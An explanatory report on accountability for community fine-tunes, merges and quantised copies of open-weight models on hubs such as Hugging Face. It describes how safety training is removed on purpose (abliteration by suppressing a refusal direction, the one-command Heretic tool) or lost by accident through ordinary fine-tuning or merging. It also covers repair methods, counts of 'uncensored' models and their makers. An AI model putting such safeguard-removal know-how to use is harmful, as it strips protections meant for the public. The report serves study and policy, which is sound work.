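# Accountability for community fine-tunes and merges of open-weight AI models

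## What are community fine-tunes and merges?

A large AI model is a set of files containing billions of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training. A program combines the weights with an input to produce text, an image or other output. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and change is called an open-weight model. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are two of the best-known families. Many people outside the big developers alter these models and publish the results. A model made by changing, combining or repackaging existing ones is called a derivative, and the model it started from is its parent. Fine-tunes and merges are two kinds of derivative.

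"Open-weight" is a less demanding label than "open source", which under the Open Source Initiative's standard definition also requires detailed information about the training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Someone who modifies an open-weight model therefore often knows little about how the original developer made it.

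Developers usually build a chat model in stages. They first pre-train it on a very large body of text, which produces a model that will continue any passage, including a harmful one. A shorter round of training on examples and ratings then turns it into an assistant. Part of that round, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also add filters and cut off abusive customers, but these protections don't come with a downloaded copy. The downloaded model still has its safety training, but its refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of its behavior, and anyone with the files can change those weights.

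Some modifiers remove a model's refusals on purpose, producing a safety-stripped model that they usually advertise as "uncensored". Others weaken refusals by accident while pursuing another goal, such as better Finnish or a particular prose style. The result is a safety-degraded model.

### From a parent model to a laptop

A modifier makes a fine-tune by continuing to train the parent model on new data. The training program goes through the examples, adjusts the weights slightly after each one to make the desired output more probable, then saves the full set of altered weights.

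An adapter achieves a similar result by training far fewer weights. The modifier leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small file of extra ones, which a user loads alongside the parent. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Most of a model's weights are in large tables called matrices. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the model then computes with W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Hobbyists who make images adopted adapters early. Longpre and colleagues recount that whole communities formed around libraries of artistic styles for the image model Stable Diffusion.

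A merge usually needs no training at all. In the simplest version, the modifier takes two models and averages them weight by weight:

merged weight = α × (weight in model 1) + (1 − α) × (corresponding weight in model 2)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of each. The sum only makes sense if the two models have the same internal layout, and in practice they tend to work well together when they descend from a common parent. A merger needs no training data.

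There are also quantised copies, which are compressed by storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller copy loses some accuracy but fits on an ordinary computer. The common file format for such copies is GGUF.

*Model Cards*, a guide for publishers on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, includes a merge of two models. One is mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4, from an account called l3utterfly, whose name suggests that it derives from Mistral 7B, released by the French company Mistral AI in 2023. The other is InfinityRP-v1-7B, from an account called Endevor. If someone else quantises the merge and a hobbyist runs the compressed file on a laptop at home, at least five parties have contributed to that file: Mistral AI, l3utterfly, Endevor, the person who merged the models and the person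 who compressed the result. None of them can see what the model is doing there, because the hobbyist's prompts never leave the laptop.

### How a hub works

Derivatives spread through hubs, public sites where people upload and download models. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the largest. Civitai, another hub, is best known for image models. A publisher opens an account, creates a repository (in effect a folder with its own web page) and puts the files in it. The account name can be a company's name, a person's name or a pseudonym like l3utterfly.

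The web page shows the model card, a description written by the publisher. Hugging Face wants it to cover the model's intended uses and limitations, how the publisher trained it, on which datasets, and how it performed in tests. But Hugging Face tells students in its own course that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". The card starts with a block of structured fields, including base_model, where the publisher can list the model's parent, or several parents for a merge. If the publisher fills it in, the hub displays the parent on the page, and visitors can search for everything that descends from a given model. If the publisher leaves it empty, that link is missing from the family tree. The hub also infers whether the derivative is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy, though the publisher can set this by hand. Publishers can also tag a model as not suitable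 for all audiences, which adds a notice that visitors can click past.

Publishers can gate a model's download, as Meta does with Llama. Visitors must then usually agree to share their username and email address with the publisher, and sometimes must also accept terms of use or supply more information. Longpre and colleagues found that gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. A gate covers only one repository, so anyone who gets access can make a derivative and upload it without a gate, whatever the licence may require.

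Visitors can often use a model without downloading anything through a Space, a small application that the hub hosts and runs in a web browser. Hugging Face encourages publishers to add one so that people can try a model without writing code. It also suggests uploading quantised copies for users with modest computers, in a separate repository that links back through the base_model field. The hub's ordinary service therefore provides much of what makes a derivative easy to use.

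### How many there are, and how they are related

Hugging Face had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Huang (2026), *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the September announcement of NVIDIA's agreed purchase. By the end of November it also had 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that the number of models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million over roughly the first seven months of the year, which works out to about 2,500 more a day.

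It is harder to say how many of these are derivatives, because counts vary widely even for a single model family. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, or over 200,000 including every model that tags Qwen. In August it counted 151,448, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that the number was above 300,000. The figures differ partly because of how "derivative" is defined, and any count that relies on the base_model field misses parents that publishers didn't name.

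The most detailed map of these relationships is in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which links 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to whatever parents their publishers logged. For example, the tree for Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, has 147 members over five generations. IBM's original has eighteen direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

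The same pattern holds more widely. Quantised copies and adapters mostly have no recorded descendants, lines of descent continue through fine-tunes, and merges are much rarer than the other types. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 recorded links between a fine-tune and its parent. Their counts of longer chains imply that about 41,000 of those fine-tunes also had a recorded grandparent, and only about 11,000 had a great-grandparent. Most trees are therefore wide and shallow, with many models derived directly from one popular model, although a few lines run to nearly 40 generations.

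They also compared the structured data on the models' pages, such as language, task and licence. Two fine-tunes of one parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. People who modify models seem to push them in similar directions, towards English, shorter model cards and looser licences.

All of this describes only the recorded part of the family tree, and two models can be related without anyone having recorded it. About a third of the models had no model card, though models with recorded relatives nearly always had one. Longpre and colleagues thought the hub's data was patchy enough that they paid trained annotators to trace the ancestry of the most popular models by hand.

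### Who gets the downloads

Most models on Hugging Face have almost no users. Longpre and colleagues used the site's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Of 1.88 million models, the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, and 2,875 models accounted for 49.6%. This pattern, in which a few items get much of the use and a very large number get hardly any, is called a long tail.

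According to The AI Wire, the hub's figures for summer 2026 look even more concentrated, with 85.6% of models under 200 lifetime downloads and 1.5% of repositories getting 99.2% of all downloads. But the two sets of figures don't fit together as a trend, because the number of models with 200 or more downloads would have halved, from 851,000 to about 426,000, while the hub grew by more than a million models. The counting methods probably differ, though both sets show a small share of models getting most of the downloads.

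Derived models account for a large share of downloads among the most popular models. Fine-tunes received 21% of these downloads, models with further pre-training 16% and quantised copies 4%. Longpre and colleagues attribute 7% of downloads to models that had been modified two or more times. These percentages don't measure hobbyists' work specifically, because the definition of a derived model covers any model that inherits another's weights. A company's chat version of its own pre-trained model would count.

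Companies' share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individual users with no visible affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Much of the remaining traffic passes through redistributors, accounts that repackage other people's models, mostly as quantised copies. Three of them (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) had over 22% of recent downloads. Qwen itself had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models that The AI Wire mentions. People then build further derivatives from the repackaged models. Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune builds, as the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, after Qwen and Google.

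A rule on derivatives that reached only a few thousand repositories would cover about half of all downloads but miss millions of models. Downloads are also only a rough guide to use, and an even rougher one to harm. Automated software repeatedly downloads some old models that nobody seriously uses. One person can also download a model once and use it to run a website with thousands of visitors.

### Three parts of accountability

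Holding someone accountable for a derivative requires three things. The first is identity, meaning that somebody knows who published the model. The second is disclosure, meaning that the publisher says what they started from and what they changed. The third is consequence, meaning that a court, a regulator or the hub can act against the publisher or the model, for example through a fine, a ban or the removal of a page.

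Any one of these can exist without the others. A well-known company can upload a model under its own name and leave the model card blank. An anonymous account can carefully document its datasets, settings and test results in the card, but a court can't summon the account's owner without knowing who that is.

In the Mistral example, the company at the start of the chain can be identified and contacted. l3utterfly is pseudonymous but included the parent's name in the model's name. The person who merged the two models listed both parents, which shows where the merge came from but not how it behaves. Hugging Face can delete the merge's page without learning who that person was, but the copy on the hobbyist's laptop will still work.

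## How does a derivative lose its parent's safety training?

Safety-stripped models, whose makers removed the refusals on purpose, can behave like safety-degraded models, which lost them by accident. Someone who strips a model knows what it will do, but someone who degrades one may have no idea, so the fair question in that case is whether they should have tested it.

Researchers measure the loss by sending a model a list of harmful requests before and after the change and comparing the share it fulfils, called the compliance rate. Another AI model usually judges the answers, because the lists contain hundreds or thousands of requests.

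### Removing refusals on purpose

As a model processes a request, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusal in chat models depends on one pattern in these activations, which is strong when the model is about to refuse and weak when it isn't. Suppressing that pattern makes the model answer many requests it would otherwise refuse, with little effect on its other abilities.

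A modifier can make the suppression permanent by editing the weights without retraining, a method known as abliteration. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites compliance rates of up to about 80% for Qwen chat models that Arditi and colleagues edited this way. Retraining a model on compliant answers has a similar effect.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety training leaves in place the knowledge of harmful subjects a model gained in pre-training, and mainly teaches the model to connect a harmful request to a refusal. To test this, they took a Llama model that had stopped refusing after further training and replaced its final-layer activations with those of the version that still refused. The swap restored 97% of the earlier version's preference for refusing words over complying ones. The further-trained model could still recognise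 a harmful request, but recognising it no longer led to a refusal. Both deliberate edits and unrelated training can break this connection.

### Losing refusals by accident

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues reported that harmless training data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, after removing the safety-related questions. The fine-tuned models complied more often than the originals with HEx-PHI, their test set of 330 harmful instructions, which many later researchers have adopted.

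Later studies found the same thing with other models and data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers small Llama and Mistral models trained on 14,624 examples from each of the same two collections. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher compliance with harmful requests after training on maths problems, sentiment labels and code.

Guo and colleagues found some of the steepest losses. They fine-tuned all 8 billion weights of the chat model Llama-3.1-8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, and its compliance rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% after the same training. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection, since the rate for a version of Llama first trained on about 10,000 refusals still rose from 0% to 59.6%.

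Screening out examples that push the weights against the earlier safety training reduces such losses but falls well short of preventing them, so a few unlucky examples can't fully explain the problem. When Guo and colleagues chose the 100 examples that conflicted least with the safety training, compliance still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100.

This experiment is harsher than much of what hobbyists do. Training on the 100 examples also cut the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Training on 5,000 examples cut it to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Someone modifying the model would probably notice that something had gone wrong. When Guo and colleagues instead trained a LoRA adapter on 100 examples, compliance was only 2.4% and the model kept nearly all of its knowledge.

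With 5,000 examples, however, the adapter raised compliance with harmful requests to 44.8% while the MMLU score stayed at 65.3%. For community fine-tunes, cases like this matter more than the dramatic collapse, because the model still works well and so its maker has little reason to check it.

The size of the loss also depends on the subject matter and the parent. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) used LoRA to train Llama-3-8B on four tasks. The model's compliance rate on HEx-PHI rose from 1.2% to 3.5% after training on software tool use, 11.7% after code, 14.8% after reasoning problems and 38.9% after doctor-patient conversations. The same medical conversations raised the newer Llama-3.1-8B's rate only from 5.9% to 9.8%.

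Other results suggest the danger is easy to overstate. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that earlier experiments used arbitrary training settings. They trained four models with LoRA, tracked how well each one learned its task, as a practitioner would, and asked each model 1,840 harmful questions. The share of harmful answers generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell back. Both 8-billion-weight models ended about as safe as they had begun. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, became less safe, while Qwen3-4B, which gave harmful answers to 27.0% of the questions before training, became safer on most tasks.

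Some apparent losses of safety training were measurement errors. After training on science questions with one-letter answers, Qwen3-4B often answered harmful questions with a single letter too. The model was broken, but these answers could not help anyone do harm. The judging model still marked many of them as unsafe, and the recorded rate of harmful answers reached 48.7%.

Studies that fine-tune the same parent on the same data can report different increases in harmful answers. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used the same model, problems and judging model, and also trained with LoRA, but reports a rise from 7.9% to 14.7% on HEx-PHI, a list of harmful questions, and from 11.3% to 28.3% on another list, DirectHarm. The two teams used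 different training settings and different harmful questions. A modifier therefore can't tell from the training data alone whether refusals have survived, and a single test may not be enough to show it either.

### What audits of public fine-tunes find

Unlike those researchers, who made their own fine-tunes, Han and Takahashi tested ones that other people had published on Hugging Face. They started from about 2,700 recorded derivatives of four small models, picked a varied set with informative model cards, and compared each one with the chat version of its parent on 15 public benchmarks.

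Across eight Llama models, the safety score fell by an average of 4.9 points out of 100. One of the eight was the original Llama-3.2-1B from before its training as an assistant, rather than a community fine-tune. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Four Qwen derivatives showed no average loss. General knowledge and reasoning fell more, by over 9 points in both families. Han and Takahashi conclude that the damage is "not a uniform safety collapse".

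Individual derivatives differed widely from these averages. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen derivative made for programming, lost 13.5 points on safety. Another Qwen derivative, made for calling software functions, gained 18.5 points, but it also refused many more harmless requests, so it had become less willing to answer in general.

A derivative's score is also a poor guide to its maker's intentions. An abliterated Llama model lost only 1.9 points, far less than Sushi-Coder, which is described as a programming model. A regulator that wanted to treat deliberate removal more severely than accidental loss would need evidence of what the modifier did and knew, as well as a test result.

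The sample is small and not random. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models, whose makers may be more careful than most, but they also included some altered to be unsafe. Their averages are therefore not a reliable estimate for the whole hub.

### What a merge keeps

Merging uses no new training data, so a merged model's refusals depend on its parents and the proportions in which they are combined. Suppose two fine-tunes, A and B, are merged by weighted average, and that safety training had moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.60. If both fine-tunes still have 0.60, every average of the two is 0.60. If B's maker removed its refusals, moving the weight back to 0.50, an equal merge has 0.55, and a merge with an 80% share of A has 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58. Real refusals depend on many weights, and behaviour doesn't change in proportion to them. A model whose weights are halfway back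 to their values before safety training may refuse nearly everything the safety-trained model did, or very little.

Merges work at all because fine-tunes of one parent usually stay close to it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound for an equal merge of models θ₁ and θ₂:

error of the merge − average error of the two models ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

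Here ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights, and L limits how sharply the error can curve as the weights change. Halving the distance cuts the possible extra error to a quarter. If failing to refuse counts as an error, the same reasoning suggests that merging two closely related models that both refuse harmful requests should produce a model that also refuses them.

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that they passed on misalignment along with expertise. By contrast, Farn and colleagues averaged two models that both refused nearly all harmful requests, a chat model and a version of it fine-tuned for software tools. The merged model also refused nearly all of them. Its compliance rate on HEx-PHI was 2.4%, compared with 1.2% for the chat model and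 3.5% for the fine-tune.

The difference lies mainly in the parent models. Hammoud and colleagues were concerned with merges that include a misaligned parent, whereas both parents of the software-tools merge still refused. However, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* that merging can expose weaknesses left over from pre-training even when every parent is safety-trained.

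One unsafe parent does not always make a merged model unsafe. Farn and colleagues also merged their medical fine-tune, which had a compliance rate of 38.9%, back into its original chat model. A plain weighted average lowered the rate to 4.1% and kept the medical skill, while two more elaborate merging methods lowered it only to about 24%. Compliance rose as they gave the fine-tune a larger share of the merge.

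The size of each parent's weight changes also affects what survives a merge. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), merges of a model trained to refuse with one trained to classify kept the refusals and lost most of the classification skill. The refusal training had changed each layer's weights four to five times as much as the classification training, so it dominated the average. In the same way, a parent stripped of its safety training could outweigh one that kept it if its changes were larger.

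A person who merges models can degrade safety without training anything or intending harm, for example by adding an "uncensored" model because they like its prose. But the "uncensored" label was a warning, so it is harder to call the loss of safety an accident.

### Can a blend be less safe than the base model?

Some people merge a chat model with its own base model, which has been pre-trained but not safety-trained. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, recommend such merges because they are less overconfident than the chat model and often more accurate than either parent. They respond to the safety concern by arguing that anyone can already download the base model, and that any merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

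Their own measurements don't quite support a guaranteed minimum level of safety. They tested nine blends of Qwen2.5-7B, with the chat model's share ranging from 10% to 90%. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language on which higher scores are safer, the base model scored 60.3 and all nine blends scored lower, between 57.8 and 59.3. On a test of hazardous knowledge, where higher scores are less safe, all nine blends of Google's Gemma-3-12B scored higher than both the base model and the chat model. The gaps are under three points and may be noise, but they are in the less safe direction.

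Each weight in a merged model lies between the corresponding weights of its two parents, but the model's behaviour may not. The case for blending relies on the merged model being able to outperform both parents. On a hard knowledge test, the Gemma base model scored 42.4% and the chat model 39.8%, while a blend with a 40% chat share scored 44.3%. By the same reasoning, a blend can also be less safe than either parent.

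The base model is also a weak standard of comparison, because it makes a poor assistant. On a test of following instructions, Gemma's base model scored 19.4%, its chat model 77.1%, and the blend with a 90% chat share 76.2%. Yet the blend scored only 58.2 on ToxiGen, compared with 86.4 for the chat model and 43.2 for the base, so it had lost most of the measured safety gain. It was still a capable assistant, which is more useful to someone with bad intentions than a base model that only continues text.

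Hu and colleagues' narrower claim is better supported. A skilled user gains little when someone publishes the blend, because both parents are public and blending them needs no special hardware. ToxiGen measures toxic language rather than refusal, so these results don't show how often the blends comply with harmful requests.

### Repairing accidental damage

A few safety examples are often enough to reverse accidental loss. After Guo and colleagues broke a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought its rate of compliance with harmful requests back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. This fits their view that the model can still detect harmful requests and only the link between detecting and refusing them is lost.

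SafeMERGE repairs a fine-tune by merging, without retraining it. Djuhera and colleagues train a second adapter on examples of safe answers to harmful requests. They then subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's, which shows roughly the direction in which the developer's training moved each layer. If the fine-tune's changes to a layer depart too far from that direction, they blend the layer with its counterpart in the second adapter. They leave the other layers unchanged to preserve what the fine-tune has learned.

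The table gives their results for models trained on school maths problems, with compliance rates on DirectHarm.

| Model | Original compliance | After fine-tuning | After SafeMERGE | Maths accuracy, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% → 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% → 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% → 72.9% |
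| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% → 78.4% |

Three of the four repaired models complied less often than the originals, and none lost much accuracy. A simple merge with the chat model, which had worked well for Farn and colleagues, did worse here. It left Qwen-2.5-7B with a compliance rate of 17.7% and cut its maths accuracy from 77.0% to 65.7%.

The most demanding step is training the safe adapter, which takes at most a few thousand public examples. A modifier can reuse the adapter for other fine-tunes of the same parent, and the merging runs on an ordinary processor. The method requires the weights of both the base model and the chat model. Djuhera and colleagues tested only direct harmful requests, not prompts designed to get around refusals, so the repaired models may be less robust than the table suggests.

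Someone who has accidentally degraded a model's safety training can test for the damage and repair it on a modest budget. Testing and repair don't help when a modifier deliberately removes the refusals, because that person has no reason to restore them. Preventing deliberate removal would require safeguards that survive modification, which only the parent's developer can build in before release.

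## How many safety-stripped models are there, and who makes them?

Hugging Face hosts roughly 6,000 to 12,000 safety-stripped language models, depending on who counts them and how. They make up less than half a percent of the models on the hub, and most are quantised copies of a few thousand originals.

Researchers reached these numbers by searching model names, tags and model cards, because loading and questioning each of thousands of models would take too much time and hardware. They are mostly counting what publishers say about their models, which explains much of why the researchers' counts differ.

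### Three counts

The largest count, in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), is 12,182 safety-stripped models on Hugging Face. They consist of 3,471 originals, 8,164 quantised copies and 547 merges. 10a Labs is a security company, so it has a commercial interest in how serious the problem looks. Its staff searched the site for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through the full output of 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates they found and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 repositories, which date from January 2024 to early March 2026, are the 12,182 models and 178 datasets of harmful material.

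*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. The search used 18 terms, including "uncensored", "abliterat" and "unfilter", and left out image generators. Another of the terms, "roleplay", is a weaker sign of safety-stripping, because people can train a model to play characters without removing its refusals. Some of the 8,608 repositories therefore probably don't contain safety-stripped models.

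Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find models that don't advertise what they are. One example is ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. Its card doesn't mention safeguards, but it does list a training dataset known for harmful content. The researchers collected 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets and linked each one to whatever its maker had built it from. A program then learned to label each model partly from its relatives. It starts with a list of numbers, h, that encodes a model's description and parentage, and updates that list from the model's neighbours in the network:

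h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

The sum runs over every neighbour u of model v. W is a table of learned weights, and αᵥᵤ is the learned importance of neighbour u to model v. The last step turns the result into a probability that model v is uncensored. The program flagged 11,598 models.

The program correctly classified 98.9% of models with known labels, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search. This test was fairly easy, though, because the uncensored examples were listed in a directory of uncensored models or tagged "uncensored", and the safe ones came from established organisations whose descriptions mentioned safety training. A hobbyist's model with a nearly empty model card is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues also ran 84 of the models the program had flagged and confirmed that all were uncensored.

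| Count | Period | Method | Total | Quantised copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Search terms, then sorting by GPT-5 | 12,360 | 66% |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | Search terms | 8,608 | At least 54% |
| Lin and colleagues | Up to July 2025 | Links between models and datasets | 11,598 | 75% |

### Why the totals differ

All three totals count repositories, not distinct sets of weights. If one person strips a model and three others each upload a quantised copy, the count rises by four, although only one person removed refusals. The 3,471 originals are therefore a better guide to how often someone has deliberately stripped a model.

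The definitions differ too. Lin and colleagues count any model without effective safeguards, including some that never had safety training. Their list includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral AI published as a pre-trained base model, and GPT-J, an early open model released before chat assistants were common. Three Mistral releases and four of these older models account for about 40% of downloads on the list. The list is useful to someone asking which models criminals could use, but its total overstates the number of safety-stripped derivatives, and its download counts greatly overstate their popularity.

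10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the candidates in a single pass, without a human check, and didn't measure how often GPT-5 was wrong. Sorting errors could make the totals too high or too low.

Two news reports give lower numbers for mid-2026. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from the end of May, puts the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. The figure comes from the hub's own listings, so it counts models by their label. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives more than 6,500 for July, counting models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", but doesn't say who counted them. Heretic is a tool for removing refusals. The two figures don't show growth between May and July, because the second covers more labels.

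Counts from tags miss models whose makers used other words and models that have since disappeared. One account in the 10a Labs data, Triangle104, had 936 quantised copies on Hugging Face when the company collected the data, and all of them have since disappeared.

None of these totals covers other hubs. Lin and colleagues found that a third of their models had also spread to five other platforms. 10a Labs left out the Chinese hubs ModelScope and Gitee, private repositories, and direct downloads. The counts also barely cover image models, which Sokhansanj excluded partly because people modify them so routinely that they are harder to track.

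### Their share of the hub

*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, just before the 10a Labs data ends. The 12,182 models in the 10a Labs count are 0.46% of that total, and the originals alone are 0.13%. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of the hub in September 2025, when it had just over 2 million models. The share among language models must be higher, because the hub's total also includes models for images, speech and other purposes.

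Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads across the whole set of safety-stripped models, with figures missing for about a tenth of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, had 38.4 million at the time. Safety-stripped models are thus a small part of what people download from Hugging Face, but they are easy to find and many people have downloaded them.

### How often they comply

A model called "uncensored" may still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj tested this by giving 50 prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The prompts included requests for drug recipes, a phishing script aimed at elderly people, and systems that EU or Chinese law restricts. GPT-5 graded the answers, counting partly helpful ones as compliance. Sokhansanj also graded 300 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of them.

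The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. Compliance with plainly harmful instructions rose from about zero to more than 75%, and compliance with prompts asking for biased content rose least. The most compliant model was a merge, XortronCriminalComputingConfig. It refused less often than BlackSheep-24B, one of the models merged to make it.

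The 80% figure doesn't apply to all 8,608 repositories. Eighteen of the 20 modified models have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the test provides little evidence about the role-play models that the search included. The smallest models tested had about 14 billion weights, while the most common size in the census is about 8 billion. Not all 20 modified models were made from the five unmodified ones, so the test compares two groups rather than the same models before and after modification.

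Lin and colleagues found a somewhat smaller gap on a different set of 55 prompts. Uncensored models answered 69.3% of them and censored models 23.1%. The scoring was cruder because it counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a response. Both tests still support the point that models with these labels usually behave as labeled.

### Who removes the refusals

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers, accounts that publish their own safety-stripped models. About 640 of them (61%) had published only one, and together they made less than a fifth of these models. The 22 most prolific producers made 31%, an average of nearly 50 models each.

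The busiest producers have different specialities. Huihui-ai published 192 originals, most made from Chinese models. MuXodious modified models from 72 families in 79 days. SicariusSicariiStuff has been retraining models on data without refusals since at least January 2024.

Producers tend to modify whichever models are popular. Chinese models were the parents of 1% of new repositories in the 10a Labs data in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed near half since. Most of these repositories are based on Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's wide availability, since several top producers still work mainly with Western models.

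Most producers seem to be individuals or small groups, judging by their account names, and it is often unclear who they are. Sokhansanj tried to identify the person behind TheBloke, an account that became well known for quantised copies, but could do so only tentatively, after finding a British company with a matching name.

Some companies are also involved. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 AI models, commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models, to make a new one from Mistral-Small-24B. Venice says the new model refuses only 2.2% of requests. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged versions of it on Hugging Face, from the same accounts that repackage hobbyists' work. Venice also charges for several other uncensored models, including a version of the Chinese model GLM 4.7 Flash that someone stripped with a free tool. Unlike most of the people in this market, Venice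 is a named business with paying customers, so a court or regulator could easily find it.

### What changed in November 2025

That free tool is Heretic, developed by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann. Abliteration used to require coding and a working knowledge of a model's internals. Heretic does it with a single command, and WYSU reports that the process can take as little as a few minutes. Weidmann objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what AI may say, and sees the tool as a way around them.

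10a Labs found no Heretic models in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Average output rose from about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month afterwards. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

Heretic probably doesn't account for the whole increase. In early 2026 it produced 54% of the 338 new originals a month, leaving about 155 made in other ways, still well above the earlier average of 89. This may be partly because the earlier figure averages nearly two years in which output was already rising. Older models have also had more time to disappear from the hub before being counted, which would make the counts for the early months too low.

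Heretic seems to have changed how people take part. Just under half of its users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. It may also have changed which method is most common. Of the models Lin and colleagues had found by July 2025, 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning and 548 from abliteration. By May 2026, abliterated models outnumbered those made by all other methods, according to research from NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre, cited by WYSU.

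### Who makes the copies

Redistributors, the accounts that repackage other people's models, are far more concentrated than producers. 10a Labs counted at least 1,011 redistributors, but mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364) together made 52% of the 8,164 quantised copies. Only about a quarter of producers also redistribute, so the person who removed a model's refusals usually isn't the one who made it easy to run on a laptop.

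The company's figure of 2.4 copies per original is simply one total divided by the other:

8,164 ÷ 3,471 ≈ 2.4

The number of copies per original varies widely between accounts. Huihui-ai's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other accounts, an average of more than nine each. Everyone else's originals averaged fewer than two, and many may have had none. Some copies may also come from merges, or from originals that predate 2024 and so aren't in the count.

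Not all of these accounts set out to spread uncensored models. Mradermacher takes requests from the public and can quantise a model because one user asked for it. Its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Triangle104 chose models by looking for words like "uncensored". RichardErkhov, a student in Cyprus, has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. 10a Labs puts the uncensored share of that account's output at 6%, but 364 out of 26,000 is only 1.4%, so there is reason for some caution about 10a Labs' figures for how far each account specialises.

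It is unclear how many separate parties are involved. Sokhansanj took mradermacher to be a single contributor, but 10a Labs reports that the account describes itself as a team and that RichardErkhov claims to be a member. If that is true, the team made 40% of the copies.

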